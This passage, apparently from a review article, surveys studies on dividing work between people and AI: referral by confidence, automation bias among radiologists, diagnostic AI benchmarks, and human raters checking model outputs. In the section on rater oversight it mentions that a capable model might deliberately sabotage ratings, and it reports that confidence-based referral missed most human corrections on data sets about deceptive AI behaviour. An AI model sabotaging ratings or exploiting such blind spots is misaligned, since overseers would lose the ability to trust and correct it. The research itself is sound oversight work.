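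Routine mammograms are a weak case for the expert-first rule because the radiologist and the AI look at much the same image, so the radiologist has little information that the AI lacks, and because having radiologists read every mammogram leads to many unnecessary callbacks. A specialty in which the doctor talks to the patient could be quite different. The detection rates also don't show whether radiologists would lose skill by reading fewer normal mammograms, and even the colonoscopy studies could not settle that question.

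### What people do with a referred case

Bondi and colleagues tested how people respond to referral itself. They recruited 198 people online to judge whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had referred all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that it was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. The figures in the second and fourth rows follow from the averages in the paper.

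| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A notice that the AI had referred it | 61.9% |
| The notice and the AI's answer | About 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| The AI's answer only | About 56% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not record how long people took. Showing the AI's answer did harm because people followed it when it was wrong. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so its answer could help them less. They were also more likely to change their answers to match the AI's when they were unsure.

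Those figures give a simple test for whether to show the AI's answer. If the AI is right on a share p of the cases, showing its answer helps when

5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above 63%. In the full set of referred photographs, the AI was right on only 57.7%. A system that refers only its least confident cases will often fall below such a threshold, so it may do better to hand over the case without its answer.

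The experiment also shows a problem with using experts' average accuracy to plan referrals. Volunteers on the original wildlife project were right about 96% of the time, but that figure covers all photographs, most of which were easy. Participants who did not see the AI's answer were right on 66.3% of the referred photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighted by how often the AI was right on the referred photographs, their overall accuracy was about 60%. At that accuracy, referring 1,297 of roughly 150,000 photographs would correct only about 25 more answers than it made wrong. The participants, who were recruited online, may have been less skilled than the volunteers, but an organisation should still measure its experts' accuracy on the cases it will actually send them.

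The experiment used a form of the fallback rule and did not compare it with another rule. Unlike the screening trials, it measured over-reliance directly. Its results may depend on the task. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but their results differed in other ways.

People can do well with cases an algorithm refers to them if they have better information than it does. In a 2025 study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, 800 online participants assigned fictional patients to appointment times they were likely to keep. In each task, an algorithm assigned up to 15 of 20 patients, starting with its most confident matches, and left the rest to the participant. Participants saw more accurate estimates of who would turn up than the algorithm had. Participants and the algorithm together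 made better matches than either did alone.

The system decides which patients to refer as a fallback rule would, but it chooses how many by measuring the whole team's results. It tries different numbers of referrals, favouring those that have worked well and those it has seldom tried. Because the choices include leaving everything to the person and leaving everything to the algorithm, the best choice can't be worse on average than either. Participants did not see the algorithm's matches, so they could not over-rely on them, but they could run out of time. In a pilot with a 90-second limit, many did not finish, especially when they had more patients, so the researchers allowed two minutes.

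### Advice that radiologists did not use well

When an AI advises on every case, the expert has to decide how much weight to give it. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper. They asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without the AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists decided for themselves how to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment, whereas the chest X-ray audits described earlier combined opinions by calculation.

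The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The researchers found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect, and they treated the prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image, which is correlation neglect. For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction contains new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The right probability is then 80%, but if she gives the prediction half its proper weight,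 she multiplies the odds by only two and arrives at 67%. If the AI has instead responded only to a shadow on the image that she has already taken into account, she should stay at 50%, and even 67% is too high. So telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first error but worsen the second.

Radiologists also took longer with the AI's predictions than without them. The researchers concluded that, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. To reach this conclusion, they used the radiologists' behaviour to calculate how different ways of assigning cases would perform. The experiment did not directly test the fallback rule or the comparison rule, but the calculation supports something close to the comparison rule, with the radiologist's time also taken into account.

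Goh and colleagues found a similar failure with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial. They gave 50 physicians written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers but didn't manage to use them, perhaps partly because they had to work out what to ask. The trial tested advice, not referral, and found no clear time saving.

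### When a person and an AI do better together

The broadest summary of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, so that they could combine results from different tasks.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
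|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

AI help usually made people better, but it usually did not achieve complementarity. Results were worse for decision tasks than for tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, the gains from asking a person to review everything should shrink as models improve, and a workplace could move from the third row to the fourth by changing only its software.

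The estimate of −0.23 is probably somewhat too pessimistic. Each experiment compares the pair with whichever party scored higher alone, and in a small experiment luck has often raised that score a bit. For example, if a person and an AI are equally good, the higher of their two scores will tend to exceed their true ability. This bias would not explain the large difference between the last two rows.

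In most of the meta-analysis's experiments, a person merged the AI's judgment with their own. Very few of the experiments divided the work in advance, so the negative average is not evidence against either referral rule. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and most of the AI systems in them are far behind current ones.

### Too much trust and too little

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, but other radiologists have followed bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were right 45.5% of the time and the least experienced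 19.8%. The experiment tested neither referral rule, but it suggests a risk in any arrangement where the radiologist sees the AI's answer first.

These results don't contradict each other. A person can ignore good advice on one case and follow bad advice on the next, and the average rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show either. An organisation should therefore record how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. To make this possible, people have to record an answer before they see the advice. This takes extra time, which the organisation should also measure.

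In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess turn this idea into a method for designing advice. They treat a recommendation like a treatment in a medical trial, asking in each case what the person would decide without it and whether they would follow it. A recommendation has no effect if the person would make the same decision anyway, and it helps only if it changes the decision for the better.

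Suppose a recruiter correctly rejects nearly all applicants without a required licence, but follows the algorithm whenever it recommends one of them. Recommendations about those applicants can only do harm unless the algorithm is better than the recruiter at spotting the exceptions. A designer who aims only for accurate predictions would still include them. McLaughlin and Spiess would have the algorithm withhold recommendations in those cases and make them where the recruiter is often wrong and willing to follow advice. They showed in an online experiment with a simulated hiring task how the framework can explain why some recommendation algorithms work better than others.

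This approach resembles the comparison rule, since both require knowing where people make mistakes. But here the person still makes every decision, so the designer also has to know how people respond to advice. Those responses can change once people learn that recommendations now appear only on certain cases, just as the referral notice changed people's responses in the wildlife experiment.

### Physicians and AI working separately

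Studies that test people and AI separately avoid all these complications. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a recent example, a study in *Science*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%. Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

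The system has to gather the evidence itself. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in more detail. One language model simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only when the system or a physician asks for it.

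The hard cases were 304 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for their difficulty and teaching value. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists attempted the 56 most recent cases, averaging 11.8 minutes on each. Seventeen were primary care physicians, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so their low scores are unsurprising. Neither version compared the system with a hospital's team of specialists. The typical emergency cases are more relevant to routine work, and the AI also led by 33 points on those.

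The simulation leaves out much of what a physician might contribute, because nobody examines a patient. A physician who asks about the heart receives a written description of a murmur that another doctor has already heard and interpreted. She can't notice that the patient is grey and sweating, or that he hesitates when she asks about alcohol, unless somebody wrote it down. If a test was not in the original file, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, and they found none that gave away the diagnosis, so the simulation seems fair to both sides. Because both sides get the same information, it measures a difference in ability and excludes, by design, the advantage in information that made physicians useful in the chest-pain and bleeding studies.

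Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases also included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. This gap matters most in the routine work where a hospital would save the most time. The study did count the cost of tests, which gives some protection against a system that orders every test. In the 2025 version, one setting of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time, and its tests and visits cost about $2,400 per patient. OpenAI's o3 model on its own was right 78.6% of the time at $7,850 per patient, and the physicians' costs averaged $2,963.

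The study tested neither the fallback rule nor the comparison rule, and it could not measure over-reliance or ignored advice because the physicians and the AI worked separately. Judged by its averages alone, giving the AI every case of these kinds would seem best, but the averages do not show whether the physicians were right on any of the cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either the physicians or the AI had it would have been right on between 80% and 100% of the emergency cases. The figure would be 80% if the AI solved every case that the physicians did, and 100% if the physicians solved every case that the AI missed. A hospital deciding whether to keep physicians involved needs to know where in that range it would be.

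Other recent comparisons have similar limits. A 2026 study in *Science* reported that a language model outperformed physicians on several reasoning tasks, including some based on emergency patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but objected to a press release that referred to emergency room decisions. The task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, and nobody had to manage a patient in real time. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a review of randomised trials and other evaluations, concludes that leading models can match or beat clinicians on selected tasks, but that most studies used written cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

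Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments of the same patients. The physicians will also be able to use whatever they learn by examining the patients. If the researchers follow the patients until the right diagnoses are known, they will be able to estimate how many of the AI's mistakes a physician could correct, and for which patients.

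## Evidence from people checking the output of AI systems

AI developers also have to decide which judgements to leave to people and which to models, because training depends on judging a model's answers. In a common method, people grade or compare answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. If raters regularly mistake confident falsehoods for facts, this training rewards them. A mistake that raters share can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas a radiologist's mistake affects one patient. Developers also rely on human judgement to test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

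AI raters can do much of this checking, and they are often more accurate than the people they replace. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep people involved anyway. People may still notice things that models miss. They are also the authority on what they want, though this doesn't help with questions of fact. Finally, a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings, so developers need a check that doesn't depend on trusting it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI rater may share blind spots with the model it is checking.

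Both groups tested the fallback rule directly, as did Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The three studies are not fully independent, because Rishub Jain helped lead all of them. He left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgement. In each study, the "experts" were people recruited online who had no special knowledge of the subject matter.

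### A gain on one task

Jain's team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that produced that verdict.

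The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters, who could also search the web, were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, an expert share of about 15%. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%:

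- AI: 0.605 × 280 ≈ 169 right
- people: 0.713 × 280 ≈ 200 right.

The referrals therefore added about 30 right answers across the 1,918 sentences, which raised the overall share of right answers from 87.7% to 89.3%.

People found these sentences harder than the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. The overall figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, and people about 82%. As explained earlier, confidence is a good enough guide when experts struggle with the same cases as the model but lose less accuracy on them.

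The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing how each threshold performed on the same sentences, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62%. A later round with new ratings gave a similar result, but it used the same sentences and AI answers, so it did not test the threshold on new material.

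### How much a perfect choice could add

An organisation can calculate the most that any referral rule could gain before trying one, if it has the human and AI answers to the same cases and the correct answers. Shi and colleagues collected these for 3,957 questions from eight data sets, which covered factual knowledge, reasoning, bias, preferences between replies, and unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They gathered 35,613 ratings from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was right on 65.3%.

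| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi's team call the share that only people got right (12.7%) the opportunity, because referring those questions would correct an error. They call the share that only the AI got right (15.5%) the risk, because referring those would introduce one. Write Ω for the opportunity, R for the risk and b for the share that both got right. The AI's accuracy is then b + R, people's accuracy is b + Ω, and the ideal chooser's is b + Ω + R. The available gain is the ideal chooser's lead over the better of the two parties:

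(b + Ω + R) − max(b + R, b + Ω) = min(Ω, R).

Here the smaller share is the opportunity, so the available gain is 12.7 points and the ideal chooser reaches 78.0%.

The formula helps avoid overestimating the benefit of a referral rule when people often correct the AI. Suppose that people correct the AI on 20% of cases and the AI corrects people on only 2%. Even a perfect referral rule would then be only two percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case.

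The formula also shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of pairing people with a model. If people and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%, of the questions. The real figure was nine points lower because they tended to get the same questions wrong. The two models' errors overlapped even more. On the test questions, the correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash and 0.41 between people and a model, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with distorted photographs. Always choosing the correct answer when either model gave it would have produced 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people.

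In Xu's study, the share of questions that only people got right and the share that only the AI got right were much less balanced. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the human majority was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies the reverse on about 28%. Referring questions to people at random would therefore introduce about three errors for each one it corrected.

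### Why confidence missed the useful cases

A referral rule beats the AI alone only if it refers more questions from the opportunity than from the risk. The table compares the fallback rule's results when people had no AI help. The figures for the last study are for Sonnet on its 3,163 test questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
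|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking facts in sentences | Eight varied data sets | Eight varied data sets |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Fallback rule | 89.3% | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| Ideal chooser | Not reported | About 78% | 79.1% |
| Expert share | 15% | 1% to 7% | 10% |

In Xu's study, two rules that also used people's confidence scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 percentage points better than the fallback rule, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

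Shi's team also ran a stricter test, comparing referral rules with whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the AI. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse. The team picked these rules after seeing the test results, so an organisation choosing in advance should expect to do worse still. The fallback rule can beat the AI overall and still fail this test, because people were more accurate than the AI on some data sets and the rule left most of those questions with the AI.

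The later studies also had plenty to gain from human input, so the difference in results lies in what the AI's low confidence indicated. In Jain's fact-checking task, people were 11 points better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. In the study by Xu and colleagues, low confidence mostly indicated that a question was hard for everyone. On the 122 test-set questions where the AI was least confident, it was right on 37.7% and the human majority on 35.2%. People and the AI did make different mistakes, since picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have got 53.3% right.

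Setting a threshold was also easier for Jain's team because their AI rater had been trained for a single task and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. A single threshold for science questions, puzzles and long documents is harder to set, because the same confidence can correspond to different levels of accuracy on each. Better calibration helps only up to a point, because rescaling can't separate right and wrong answers that get the same confidence.

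On the data sets about deceptive AI behaviour, Xu's team tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting the model's confidence, and none distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones noticeably better than chance. In Shi's study, three referral methods all missed the same 59% or so of people's useful corrections on the data sets about deception and unsafe actions, compared with 3% or 4% on the others. One cause was that a model may give the same wrong answer every time. If confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers, the model then appears certain and the error never reaches a person. With Gemini, the fallback rule sent people only 54 of the 3,163 test questions and captured 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made.

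Other signals might work better. One of Shi's data sets asked whether each of several statements about a culture was true. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. A rule based on this pattern would have made good use of people, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers. The pattern also reflects the makeup of the data set, in which 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement. Telling the model this might have worked about as well, without any raters.

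Patterns found in one study may not carry over to the next. Shi's team gave a language model a list of the kinds of question on which people had beaten the AI in Xu's study and asked it to decide who should answer each new question. This method averaged about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Help that shows evidence without a verdict

People were often no better than the AI on the questions referred to them, so an obvious remedy is to give them AI help. But they may then copy the AI's mistakes, a danger also seen in the medical experiments on advice.

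Xu's team took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers to each, with a short explanation of both. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. They improved by 5.3 points on the questions it had answered incorrectly, which could be due to chance.

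In Shi's study, a similar display did more harm. It showed up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from just taking its top answer. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet alone got wrong therefore fell from 12.7% to 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206), and the ideal chooser's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. An organisation that tracked only its raters' average accuracy would not have noticed that almost half of the available gain had been lost.

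One possible reason for the difference is that Xu's team offered help only where the AI had low confidence, whereas Shi's raters also saw mistakes it made with high confidence. Showing the raters alternative answers did little to protect them from these mistakes. On two data sets where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

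Both teams also tried dividing a question into smaller parts and asking people mainly about the parts the AI was unsure about. In Xu's study, this seemed to help with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 test questions about deceptive behaviour, 14 of which the AI alone had got right. The AI had divided up the subject matter of each conversation and left out the question of whether anyone was being deceived. Shi's team told the AI to explain how each part related to the overall question, but people's accuracy where the AI was wrong still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the largest data set, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

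Jain's team identified a more promising approach, showing people what the AI had found but not what it had concluded. They tested nine displays against a condition with no help, using different people for each. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 |
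|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's verdicts helped raters most when they were right, but the harm they did when they were wrong cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an accurate quotation is still useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither misled raters nor helped them. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which gave them twice as much to read as any other display. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Every display, including the evidence alone, made raters slower.

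To test how evidence would affect a majority vote, the researchers ran another round with more ratings per sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 67 more sentences than the AI got right. This raised total accuracy to 91.3%.

### What changed with practice

The evidence accounts for only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the later round was open to people who had practised in earlier ones. The comparison in the table is fairer because all ten groups worked during the same period. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points on 280 sentences, equivalent to about 0.9 points over the full set.

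A final round tested practised raters with and without help. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of the improvement may have come from better raters being more likely to return. Majority votes were right on 85.8% in the final round, but the change is less clear because the paper gives the first round's figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

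Evidence no longer made a significant difference. With the same 62% threshold, the fallback rule reached 90.3% accuracy using unaided majority votes and 90.5% using votes from people who saw the evidence. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and overall accuracy with majority votes to 88.9%. People who could check the facts well themselves stood to gain less from the AI's conclusions, but its mistakes could mislead them just as much. A display that suits new raters may therefore need to change within months.

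### Different raters, models and questions

Specialists might have done much better than these raters, especially on the graduate-level science questions in Xu's study, where they would probably have increased the opportunity. But they could not have made the model's confidence more informative about its mistakes.

All the models were weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model leaves less to gain from choosing between its answers and people's, because the gain can't exceed the model's error rate. If a model is right on 95% of questions, the choice can add at most five percentage points to accuracy.

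Shi's team also measured their available gain of 12.7 points on questions chosen to be difficult, not on a typical workload. They looked for data sets on which a model scored below 70%, and most often rejected one because models already did too well on it. Jain's sentences came from a realistic sample of user conversations, so they are a better guide to routine fact-checking, though not to other kinds of work.

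The effects of assistance in Shi's study are also less certain than those in the table of displays. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. They also caught two errors before publication that show how easily such comparisons go wrong. On one data set, the unaided group initially had about seven ratings per question and the assisted groups about three, which made unaided people look better because more of them were voting. On another, the software discarded 26% of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed their answers, but almost none from one assisted group. This difference accounted for most of the assisted group's apparent advantage.
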